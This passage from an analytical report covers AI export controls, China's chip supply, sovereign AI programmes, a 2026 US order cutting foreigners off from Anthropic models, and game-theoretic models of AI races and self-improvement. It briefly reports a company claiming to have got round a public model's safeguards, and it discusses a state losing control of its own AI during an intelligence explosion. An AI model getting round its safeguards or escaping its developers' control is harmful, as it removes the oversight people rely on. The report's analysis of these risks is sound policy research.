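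The United States depends on the coalition too, since a war that stopped TSMC's factories would also cut off American developers' chip supply. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, but that figure compares whole economies, not AI developers.

### How a control can backfire

As satellite navigation showed, a state that fears losing its supply of a technology has a reason to build its own. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger model this in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2024). In their model, a dominant state threatens to cut other countries off from its goods or finance, and they comply with its demands only as long as complying harms them less than losing access would.

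Suppose, with invented numbers, that access is worth 10 to a customer and its best alternative is worth 2. The supplier can extract concessions worth up to 8. If the customer first spends 3 on improving the alternative until it is worth 7, the supplier can extract only 3. After subtracting what it spent, the customer ends up with 4 instead of 2, and the supplier gets 3 instead of 8. In the model, a single country can gain by protecting itself this way, but when many do so without coordinating, the world economy fragments inefficiently.

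A customer that trusts its supplier never to use the threat would expect no return on the 3 it invests. If it expects the supplier to cut it off outright with probability p, and to make no demands otherwise, the investment gains it 5p on average, which exceeds the 3 once p is above 60 per cent.

To see how a ban on chip sales affects the exclusive period, suppose a capability needs 20 units of computing work. Both sides work on it until the leader finishes. The exclusive period then begins, during which the leader sells no chips and the rival completes its remaining work alone. If the leader sold chips before this point, the rival has 6 units of work left but only a small chip industry, compared with 12 units and a larger industry if the leader banned sales from the start.

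| Sales in the first period | Work left | Rival's compute in the second period | Exclusive period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 6 units | 2 units a year | 3 years |
| Banned, and the rival's industry grows slowly | 12 units | 3 units a year | 4 years |
| Banned, and the rival's industry grows quickly | 12 units | 6 units a year | 2 years |
| Allowed, and the imported chips keep running | 6 units | 5 units a year | 1.2 years |

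The ban doubles the work left. Compared with the first row, it therefore lengthens the exclusive period unless it also more than doubles the rival's own supply. But the first row is unrealistic, because chips keep working after sales stop. In the last row, the imported chips do another 3 units of work a year. Compared with that row, the ban shortens the exclusive period only if it raises the rival's own supply more than fivefold, from 2 units a year to over 10.

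An early ban is also more likely to help the leader if the capability is two years away than if it is ten, because chip factories take years to build.

### How much computing power China has

Epoch calculates from customs and production data that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, including chips that China makes itself. This ratio of seven to one is less than half the 16 to one given by 80,000 Hours. Epoch counts chips by location, so its American share leaves out data centres that American companies run abroad, which may explain part of the difference. China also has no data centre as large as the biggest American ones. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

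Anthropic's *2028* cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It does not name the analysis, but the figures match McGuire's from December 2025. He deliberately favoured Huawei by assuming it would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. His median case halves those numbers, and Huawei's output is then under 3 per cent of Nvidia's, falling to 1 per cent by 2027.

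Huawei has since exceeded the median case but has not closed the gap. Epoch estimates that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, exactly McGuire's high figure, and will make 1.5 million in 2026. But Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips that are nearly seven times as powerful on average. Huawei's share of computing power is therefore just under 4 per cent, and at most 6 per cent within Epoch's error range. Chips from Google and Amazon add to the American total.

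Memory is currently Huawei's main constraint. Of the 1.5 million chips, about 240,000 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), half will use slower memory, and the rest will use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

As memory supplies improve, lithography will matter more. SMIC has no EUV machines, and Epoch does not expect it to get beyond the equivalent of TSMC's older 5-nanometre process this decade. SMIC's next process should increase transistor density by only 20 per cent. Huawei hopes to get round this by stacking layers of circuits, but its first AI chip of that kind is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's. The consultancy Futurum's *Escape Velocity* is more optimistic about China. It expects the country's AI chips to stop depending on foreign supply in 2027 or 2028,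 though it calls chips the hard part.

China also gets chips through smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI computing power. The range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would provide most of that computing power. Trade statistics are also consistent with large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China.

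Those estimates exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. American law generally allowed such rentals until BIS issued its November 2026 rule. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models in South-East Asian data centres, on chips they could not legally have imported. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January for a bill to close this gap, but the Senate had not passed it when Anthropic's paper came out in May.

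Washington has also loosened the controls. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the best chip previously allowed. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power that year than it could produce domestically in any year before 2028 or 2029. By Epoch's figures, they would supply more than three times Huawei's output for 2026.

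In practice, H200 sales to China stalled. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) describes shipments as held up by regulatory uncertainty while Beijing pushed domestic chips. American rules were also an obstacle. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* notes that exporters must show that sales to China will not reduce the capacity available to American customers.

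McGuire thought Beijing's refusal of an earlier, weaker Nvidia chip was almost certainly a tactic to get better ones. Washington then offered a better one, and Beijing still favoured its own chipmakers. That suggests Beijing cares more about self-sufficiency than he believed.

### Whether controls could secure a lead of a year or two

Anthropic's proposed lead of 12 to 24 months depends on cutting off chips as well as distillation. Anthropic argues that better algorithms cannot make up for a shortage of chips, because developers need chips to test those algorithms. A shortage also limits how much a developer can distill. Anthropic cites an estimate that, with stronger restrictions, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

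As a rough calculation, suppose the leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year, the illustrative rate used earlier for distillation. A six-month lag then means that the follower has about a third of the leader's effective compute. Losing a third of its chips, roughly the smuggled share, would add two months to China's lag. If distillation had been tripling China's effective compute, losing that as well would bring the lag to about 14 months. For the lag to reach 24 months, China's effective compute relative to the leader's would have to fall to about a thirtieth of its present level.

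The low end of Anthropic's range is therefore plausible if the United States closes both routes completely, but the high end is not. Even 14 months would take time to reach, because chips that smugglers have already delivered will keep working.

The opposing view is that controls give Chinese chipmakers the customers they used to lack. Epoch AI found that developers had used Western hardware to train more than 90 per cent of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024. Now Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are ordering from Huawei, which expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). These orders help pay for new production and give software engineers a reason to make their programs work on Huawei's chips.

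Such a change may be hard to reverse. Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* reports a Morgan Stanley forecast that Chinese companies will supply 86 per cent of China's $67 billion AI chip market in 2030. Brookings, an American think tank, argues that extending the controls to third countries would do little except isolate American companies.

Some of the evidence for very fast substitution is shaky. Futurum reports that Huawei's AI chip revenue grew almost fourteenfold in nine quarters, to $4.73 billion in the last quarter of 2025. That quarter alone would account for nearly two-thirds of the $7.5 billion reported for the whole year.

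The controls also did not cause all of the substitution. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and its national chip fund years before the controls began. China's chip production is growing rapidly, but not necessarily fast enough to catch up. Huawei is nearly doubling its chip output in 2026, while Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has been growing about 2.5-fold a year.

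So far, controls have probably deprived China of more computing power than they have prompted it to add. Even if Huawei would have made no AI chips without the controls, its entire output for 2026 provides less than a third of the computing power of three million H200s. The comparison is imperfect, since Beijing might have refused the H200s anyway, but it suggests that controls would lengthen the exclusive period for a capability that arrives in 2028. They could shorten it for a capability that arrives well after 2030, when China may have its own advanced memory and lithography.

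### Programmes outside the two leading countries

*The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) distinguishes strong AI sovereignty, in which a country has everything it needs for AI at home, from weak sovereignty, in which trusted allies control some of what it needs. Weak sovereignty is one form of what Späth calls managed dependency. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that in 2031 Europe will have about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 per cent and other countries 11 per cent, which would leave the United States with the remaining 69 per cent.

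The French government has promoted Mistral, a French AI developer, to investors. But in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Tübingen researcher Jonas Geiping says that Mistral has "fallen far behind" in the past two years and that Europe lacks large data centres and enough electricity.

The Gulf states have money and energy but need American permission to buy chips. The United States planned to sell 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips to the United Arab Emirates in 2025. By McGuire's count, these had half the processing power of all the AI chips that Huawei made in China that year, or closer to a quarter if Epoch's current estimate of Huawei's output is right. One American licensing decision could therefore give a small country processing power equal to a sizeable fraction of what China's leading chipmaker produced in a year.

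India launched four foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can adapt) at its AI summit in early 2026, but it has far fewer chips than the leading American developers. Experts quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic curbs revive sovereign AI debate* put the cost of closing that gap at tens of billions of dollars. Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the Indian software company Zoho, said he would not want the government to spend that much. He also notes in The Indian Express' *Anthropic halts access to new AI models after US order* (2026) that the chips are restricted, so money alone would not be enough.

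South Korea has leverage over the United States that France and India lack, because Nvidia's chips need the memory that SK Hynix and Samsung make. If the United States denied South Korea finished AI chips, South Korea could withhold memory in response.

### The order of June 2026

The order barring foreigners from Anthropic's newest models showed how quickly a supplier can withdraw access. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and gave no details of the security concern. The company announced the shutdown the same day.

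Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports for CNN that the ban followed a warning from a trusted government partner, which CNN identified as Amazon. Amazon said it had found a way round the safeguards of Fable 5, the public model, that gave it the abilities of the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had turned up only a few minor, already known flaws, which other companies' public models could also find. This explanation differs from the reported fear that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though both may have contributed to the ban.

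The government let approved organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic promised in return to address security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without being ordered to. Control over access therefore gave Washington influence over American developers as well as foreign users.

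The order made no exception for allies. *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (The News International, 2026) lists Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy among the countries the order cut off. The European Commission's spokesman said that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners. India had joined Anthropic's cyber defence initiative only weeks before the order. *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI* (Das and Aryan, 2026) quotes a security executive who said that without the models, Indian companies would need weeks instead of hours to repair flaws.

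European researchers disagreed about what to do next. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with Mythos or Fable and should instead secure access through contracts tied to data centre investment and backed by trade threats. Röttger's plan is cheaper, but a contract with Anthropic would not have helped in June, because the company had to obey the order whatever it had promised its customers. The plan would have depended on the trade threats, which only a large economy can make credibly.

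A national programme that ran its own model or an open one on American chips in its own data centre would have kept working through the June order. It would have been less capable than a programme that used Fable 5, but Washington could not have shut it down by sending Anthropic a letter. In that sense, a programme on foreign chips does erode the supplier's control. A programme on an American company's cloud does not, because the US government could order that company to stop serving foreigners, as it ordered Anthropic.

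But the supplier still controls how much such a programme can grow. If the United States stopped selling chips to the country, its data centre would keep running, but at the growth rate McGuire gives, its capacity relative to the frontier would fall to less than a quarter of its starting level within a year. If the country used a Chinese open model, as Vembu recommends for India, it would also depend on Chinese developers to publish the next one.

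These programmes still need American consent to reach the frontier, so they do not end exclusive American control. They do make that consent less specific, because a chip licence lets a buyer run many models, including ones that do not exist yet, while the June order applied to two named models.

The order may also have strengthened the case for leaving. In the example with invented numbers, a customer invests in an alternative once it thinks a cut-off is more than 60 per cent likely. Every government that lost access in June has reason to raise its estimate. For now, most of the money a government spends on an alternative will go on American chips, because there are hardly any other suppliers. McGuire argues that Huawei cannot make enough chips to build large data centres both in China and abroad. If Huawei ever has chips to spare, the United States will lose control over other countries'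 programmes as well as China's.

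## When a lead feeds itself and rivals fall further behind

Export controls keep a leader ahead by slowing its rivals. A leader in AI may also be able to widen its lead by using AI to help improve AI. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote that for this reason "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". If Amodei is right, the length of time that one state had sole control of earlier technologies, such as battleships and atomic bombs, may be a poor guide to AI, because those technologies could not help design their successors.

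### Three loops

Amodei has the research loop in mind, in which a developer uses its best model to write code, run experiments and choose what to try next, so a better model makes the next one arrive sooner. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is handing a growing share of its AI development to AI. It calls the end point recursive self-improvement, meaning a system that designs and builds its own successor without human help. Anthropic says this has not happened yet and is not inevitable.

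In the deployment loop, wider use shows a developer where its system fails, which helps it improve the system and attract more users. In the income loop, revenue buys chips to train better models and serve more customers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that the income loop already operates within individual firms. AI developers' revenue has grown about threefold a year, though investors still pay for most of their spending.

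A follower can run the same loops from a lower starting point, because it has models, customers and income of its own. The gap in capability or income widens only if the loops add to the lead faster than the follower's imitation and investment reduce it.

### The RAND model

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report from the American research institute RAND, models all three loops in a leading and a following economy. The leader has a decisive economic advantage if feedback keeps widening its lead until no policy available to the follower can restore the balance in time to matter.

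The model tracks three gaps: technology (x), which is how good each side's AI is; deployment (z), which is how much work the AI does; and hardware (h). Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. Zero therefore means parity, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. After an initial head start, the gaps change each year as follows:

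dx/dt = λx·x + β·u

dz/dt = ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = μ·y + λh·h

u is the deployment gap that the hardware allows, the smaller of z and h, and y is the gap in income. The three λ terms give the rate at which each gap grows or shrinks by itself. A gap with a negative λ shrinks as the follower copies and invests, and at −0.14 it halves in about five years. A positive λx means that a technology lead widens on its own, which is the research loop. β measures learning from deployment, and ρ measures the extra use that better technology attracts. The income loop works through μ, the effect of income on hardware. τ reduces deployment when the leader lacks the chips for it.

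During the head start of 3 to 24 months, the leader gets an extra push in all three equations. The push then fades. The income gap y equals x + u if investment adjusts quickly, but takes longer to open if investment adjusts slowly.

Whether the gaps eventually close depends on the coefficients. If hardware is plentiful, they close when

λx + λz < 0 and λx·λz > βρ.

In other words, the leads must fade by themselves, and they must fade fast enough to outweigh the way technology and deployment reinforce each other. If hardware is scarce and investment adjusts quickly, the conditions become

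λx + λh + μ < 0 and λx(λh + μ) > βμ,

provided that λz is below τ, which it always is in Sytsma's ranges.

These conditions do not include the size of the lead, so in this model small and large leads either both grow or both fade. Any positive λx makes them grow, because Sytsma assumes that deployment and hardware leads always fade by themselves. The left-hand side of the second condition is then negative or zero, so it cannot exceed the right.

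### A lead that fades and a lead that grows

Sytsma illustrates the model with several archetypes. In the "scaling wall", progress slows and followers catch up. In the "development flywheel", technology leads also fade on their own, but deployment and income strongly reinforce them.

The table below works through both, using his coefficients. It assumes that a six-month head start leaves each gap at 0.25, that hardware is scarce and that investment adjusts quickly. For simplicity, it leaves out the push that remains after the six months.

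| | Scaling wall | Development flywheel |
|---|---|---|
| λx, λz and λh | −0.25 each | −0.20 each |
| β, learning from deployment | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| ρ, use that better technology attracts | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| μ, effect of income on hardware | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| λx(λh + μ) | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| βμ | 0.0005 | 0.09 |
| Leader's income as a multiple of the follower's, at the start | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| After 5 years | 1.19 | 4.1 |
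| After 10 years | 1.06 | 22 |

The lead fades in the scaling wall because 0.06 is greater than 0.0005. In the flywheel, the lead grows even though λx is negative and research does not feed itself, because 0.02 is less than 0.09.

By year 20 the flywheel would make the leader nearly two million times richer than the follower, an absurd result that arises because the coefficients never change. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap could settle at a very large but finite size. The model is therefore more useful for judging whether a gap widens than how wide it gets.

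The flywheel also needs very strong feedback. With β at 0.9, learning alone gives a leader that deploys twice as much AI as its rival an 87 per cent lead in technology within a year, before any of it fades. Nobody has measured an effect that large. A μ of 0.1 corresponds to spending about 10 per cent of national income on AI infrastructure, which Sytsma compares to wartime mobilisation. If μ fell below about 0.036, the gap would close.

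The outcome also depends on how fast knowledge spreads. In Sytsma's simulations, a technology lead fades by at most 0.30 a year, which halves it in 2.3 years. Gan's diffusion rate for AI is 10.6 per cent a month, or about 1.3 a year. If that rate replaced 0.20 in the flywheel, λx(λh + μ) would be 0.13, above the 0.09 needed for the lead to fade. The comparison is rough, because the two models measure capability on different scales and Gan's rate is itself a scenario.

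### What the simulations found

Since most of the coefficients are uncertain, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from these ranges:

| Coefficient | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| λx | −0.30 to 0.50 | How fast research becomes obsolete; estimates of how much automation could speed it up |
| λz | −0.36 to −0.09 | The spread of smartphones |
| λh | −0.37 to −0.10 | The time it takes to build chip factories and data centres |
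| μ | 0.003 to 0.1 | AI spending of 0.3 to 10 per cent of national income |
| τ | 0.1 to 0.9 | No precedent |
| β and ρ | 0 to 1 | No precedent |

He calls a run DEA-100 if the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If the two started with equal incomes, the leader's would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. If a leader that far ahead spent a tenth of its income on hardware, one year of that spending would equal ten years of the follower's total output.

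Across all the runs, 51 per cent reached DEA-100 and 21 per cent converged. In the remaining 28 per cent, the gap widened more slowly, and the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years. Sytsma counts these runs as decisive economic advantages too because the lead is growing, though few governments would call a 30 per cent lead decisive.

A longer head start made the gap bigger but hardly affected whether it widened. With fast investment, the share of runs that reached DEA-100 rose from 46 per cent after a three-month head start to 62 per cent after 24 months. With slow investment, it rose from 39 to 58 per cent. In every case, about a fifth of the runs converged.

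The research loop was present in 1,942 of the 2,024 DEA-100 runs. The income loop drove 80 of the others, and the deployment loop drove two. But these numbers depend heavily on the range that Sytsma chose for λx. Five-eighths of the range is positive, and any positive value makes the gap widen, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs had to diverge. Of the other 1,500 or so, more than half converged and only about one in 18 reached DEA-100. For someone who doubts that AI research feeds itself, the simulations are therefore evidence that a 100-fold gap is unlikely.

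The top of that range is also questionable. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software becomes twice as efficient every six months, and assumes that automated research would quadruple that pace. He also assumes that half of software progress counts towards the quality of technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. This adds about 0.53 a year to the technology gap, which he rounds down to 0.5 and uses as the maximum for λx.

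However, an extra 0.53 a year is a constant push, whereas λx grows with the existing gap. The two are equal only when the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Above that, Sytsma's version makes the lead grow ever faster. With a constant push and a lead that otherwise fades at 0.15 a year, the technology gap would level off at about 33-fold if there were no other loops, which is still enormous.

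### How much the follower can do

Sytsma also tests what the follower could do once the leader is five times as rich. In what he calls full-stack denial, the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and the supply chains needed to expand its hardware. In ecosystem containment, the follower uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries. The table shows the share of DEA-100 runs in which each response kept the gap below 100-fold until year 20.

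| Response | With the research loop | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 10% |
| Medium containment | 0.6% | 15% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19% |

The research loop looks almost unstoppable here partly because of how Sytsma defines the responses. Even strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, so it can stop a technology lead from feeding itself only if λx started below 0.06, and most of the positive range is well above that.

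Some of the successes are also only delays. In the flywheel example, the leader is five times as rich as the follower after about six years and would be 100 times as rich seven years later. If the follower responds with medium denial at the five-fold point, the gap takes another 19 years to reach 100-fold instead of seven. That is after year 20, so the run would count as a success even though the gap is still growing.

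Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully, but the results show that both matter. An early start helps against the research loop, where strong denial succeeds about 25 per cent of the time if the follower begins early. Without the loop, strong denial works about equally well at a range of early starting points, and at a five-fold gap it succeeds three times as often as weak denial.

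A follower may not be able to carry out full-stack denial. China, for example, would have to restrict the chip supply of a country that designs the best chips and holds most of the world's AI computing power. The leader is much better placed to use this policy.

### Whether AI research already feeds itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects several of AI developers' own measures, which suggest that the research loop is getting stronger. In a survey published with Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had raised their productivity about fourfold. The amount of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the company's 2025 models.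 OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

None of these figures measures how much faster AI itself is improving. An engineer who produces eight times as much code may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish. People can also overestimate how much the tools help them. Technical workers in a broader survey by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported gains between 1.4-fold and twofold. An earlier study found that AI made the programmers it studied less productive.

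*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also examines when the loop could produce self-sustaining acceleration, which means progress that keeps speeding up without any more researchers, training computers or other outside inputs. Fully automating research is not enough. Ideas usually get harder to find, so a fixed number of automated researchers whose ability stayed the same would make slower and slower progress.

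The paper estimates that algorithms became about three times as efficient each year while research effort also tripled. A more efficient algorithm needs less training compute to reach a given capability. If these estimates are right, research effort must double for efficiency to double. For progress to sustain itself, each doubling of efficiency must therefore improve AI enough to double research effort again.

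The paper uses the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate how close AI is to this. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score, so each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent for the loop to sustain itself. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and Opus 4.8. If AI made research four times as productive over that period, the gain was about 9 per cent a point, and doubling efficiency would increase research effort by just under half, which is substantial but not enough. If AI only doubled research productivity, the gain was about 4 per cent a point.

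This result depends heavily on the estimates used. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting every stage of development. If research effort still only triples, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent a point, and a fourfold gain would be enough to pass it. But research effort may have grown much faster recently, as OpenAI's figure suggests, and that would raise the threshold again. The effect of each point is probably also increasing. In a note on the paper, METR researchers say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

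Even a self-sustaining loop may run into bottlenecks. Suppose two parts of a training process each account for half of its cost, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The total cost falls only to 50.5 per cent of what it was, so the whole process is less than twice as efficient. Progress would then jump and slow again unless AI could also improve the other part.

Acceleration could also be limited to tasks whose results computers can check easily, such as coding and mathematics, while AI improves more slowly at running a business or planning a campaign. A state could then be far ahead in the skills that improve algorithms but only slightly ahead in the ones that matter for its power. The cyber capabilities of frontier models are probably closer to the easily checked tasks, so a lead might feed itself there before it does in most of the economy.

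### Whether a short lead could become permanent

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the first project to build superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one great enough for "complete world domination". The argument relies on an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI so quickly that a lead of months becomes a huge difference in capability. The leader could then turn its technological lead into military superiority and prevent its rivals from ever catching up.

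An intelligence explosion does not by itself lengthen the exclusive period. Suppose a leader's capability doubles after 12 months, then after another 6, then after 3, and so on, and a follower goes through the same stages six months later. After 23 months and a week, the leader has doubled its capability five times and the follower only once, so the leader is 16 times as capable. If nothing interferes, the follower still reaches the leader's current level six months later.

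A 100-fold income gap in Sytsma's model can also mean very different time lags, depending on how fast the leader grows. If the leader's income grows by 30 per cent a year, it was at the follower's present level about 17.5 years ago. If its income doubles every month, it was at that level less than seven months ago. Sytsma says that a decisive economic advantage does not mean the leader can force others to obey.

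A short exclusive period therefore becomes permanent only if something stops the follower from going through the same stages. The leader might stop it deliberately, using what it gained during that period. Or the feedback loops might depend on something that both sides need but only one can have. For example, the follower cannot repeat what the leader did if the leader's income lets it buy most of the world's chips, or if the customers whose use improves a model all choose the leader's. Knowledge that keeps spreading, however, limits how far behind the follower can fall.

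In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the leader would get far enough ahead to stop anyone. Like Katzke and Futerman, they think a short lead may not be decisive if capability grows smoothly. For example, a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Military power also depends on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and progress in robotics has been slow, so a state with much better AI might not be able to manufacture what it needs in time.

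A large lead may also be hard to get. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that catching up can be easier than advancing the frontier, partly because a follower can distill the leader's models. They concede that this may change if AI starts finding more efficient algorithms by itself. This objection is therefore weakest in the situation Bostrom worried about, where the research loop is running.

Theft is a stronger objection. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which AI companies are generally at level two or three, while keeping out the most capable states requires level five. They think the companies are very unlikely to reach the top levels within a few months. If the research loop is powerful, a stolen model is worth more, because it can also do research for the thief. The leader would still have more chips to run it on, so theft might shorten the lag without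 removing it. A rival that could not steal the model might try to sabotage the project instead.

An intelligence explosion also makes it more likely that the leader loses control of its own AI, because it leaves less time to test each system before that system helps build the next. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see this as a reason to doubt that any state would gain a decisive strategic advantage, even if an explosion is likely. They do not claim any of their objections is conclusive, and companies might, for example, use AI to improve their security. But a state that cannot control its most powerful AI does not have exclusive control of it, even if no other state has anything comparable.

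## How the value of being first affects the decision to race

A state has more reason to race for an AI capability if it expects to be the only one that has it. If a rival would have the same capability six months later, coming first is worth less, and the state has less reason to take risks to get there. The decision depends on how much more the first state gains than the second.

Most game-theoretic models of an AI race take the difference in payoff between winning and losing as given. One side builds the technology, and the other does not and receives an assumed payoff. The models then predict how each side would behave. A high payoff for the loser can represent friendly relations with the winner, permission to use its system, or an exclusive period so short that losing hardly matters.

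### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a team can make up for low capability by taking fewer precautions.

The winner's level of safety is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster that gives every team a payoff of 0. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. When e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

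Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All n teams then choose the same level of safety, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. Against that, it adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss balance at

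s = µ/(en),

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. Enmity and the number of teams therefore both reduce safety.

The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas with µ set to 1. At that value, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as the greatest possible advantage in capability.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
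|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The race is safest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are, because that knowledge gives some teams a reason to take risks. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to have a chance of winning, and two teams that know they are close cut theirs to get ahead.

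Adding teams can make the race less dangerous. If teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than precautions, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. When µ, the importance of capability relative to precautions, is 6 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

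Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. Sharing technology would reduce enmity even between states that still distrust each other, because losing the race would harm the loser less.

### What the second state gets

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that exactly one of two countries develops AGI. The first mover gets a payoff of A, and the second country gets B from using the first country's AGI. Only the first country can therefore build AGI, and B depends on how much the second country can use that AGI.

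Each country chooses between baseline development and accelerated development, which is faster because it puts less effort into reducing risks. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss, c, which represents dangers such as misuse, war or an AGI that nobody controls.

The table gives country 1's expected payoffs, and country 2's mirror them. The last two columns use invented values of 100 for A, 0.3 for x and 10 for c.

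| Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 1's payoff | If B is 0 | If B is 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | 50 | 80 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 60 | 78 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 20 | 62 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 40 | 70 |

If the country that comes second gets nothing, each country does better by accelerating, whether the other holds back (60 against 50) or accelerates (40 against 20). Both therefore accelerate and get 40 each, when they could have had 50 each by holding back. If the country that comes second gets 60, a country does better by holding back as long as the other does too (80 against 78). Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium, but so is mutual acceleration.

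Accelerating is the better choice in every case if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

This condition depends only on the difference between A and B. If AGI were worth ten times as much to both countries but the gap between first and second stayed the same, neither would have a stronger reason to race. With the numbers above, restraint becomes possible once B exceeds 50.

Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium for any B below A because both countries face the full danger, c, as soon as one of them accelerates. The second country adds no further danger by accelerating, so it may as well try to win. B could exceed A if the second country were able to copy the first one's work and avoid its mistakes, and restraint would then be the only equilibrium. Abraham and colleagues call this plausible but leave it to future work.

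They also study a race in which countries choose again in every round. With probability p, AGI does not arrive in a given round, and the countries earn income from ordinary progress in AI instead. Suppose each keeps to one pace until AGI arrives. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium if

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F,

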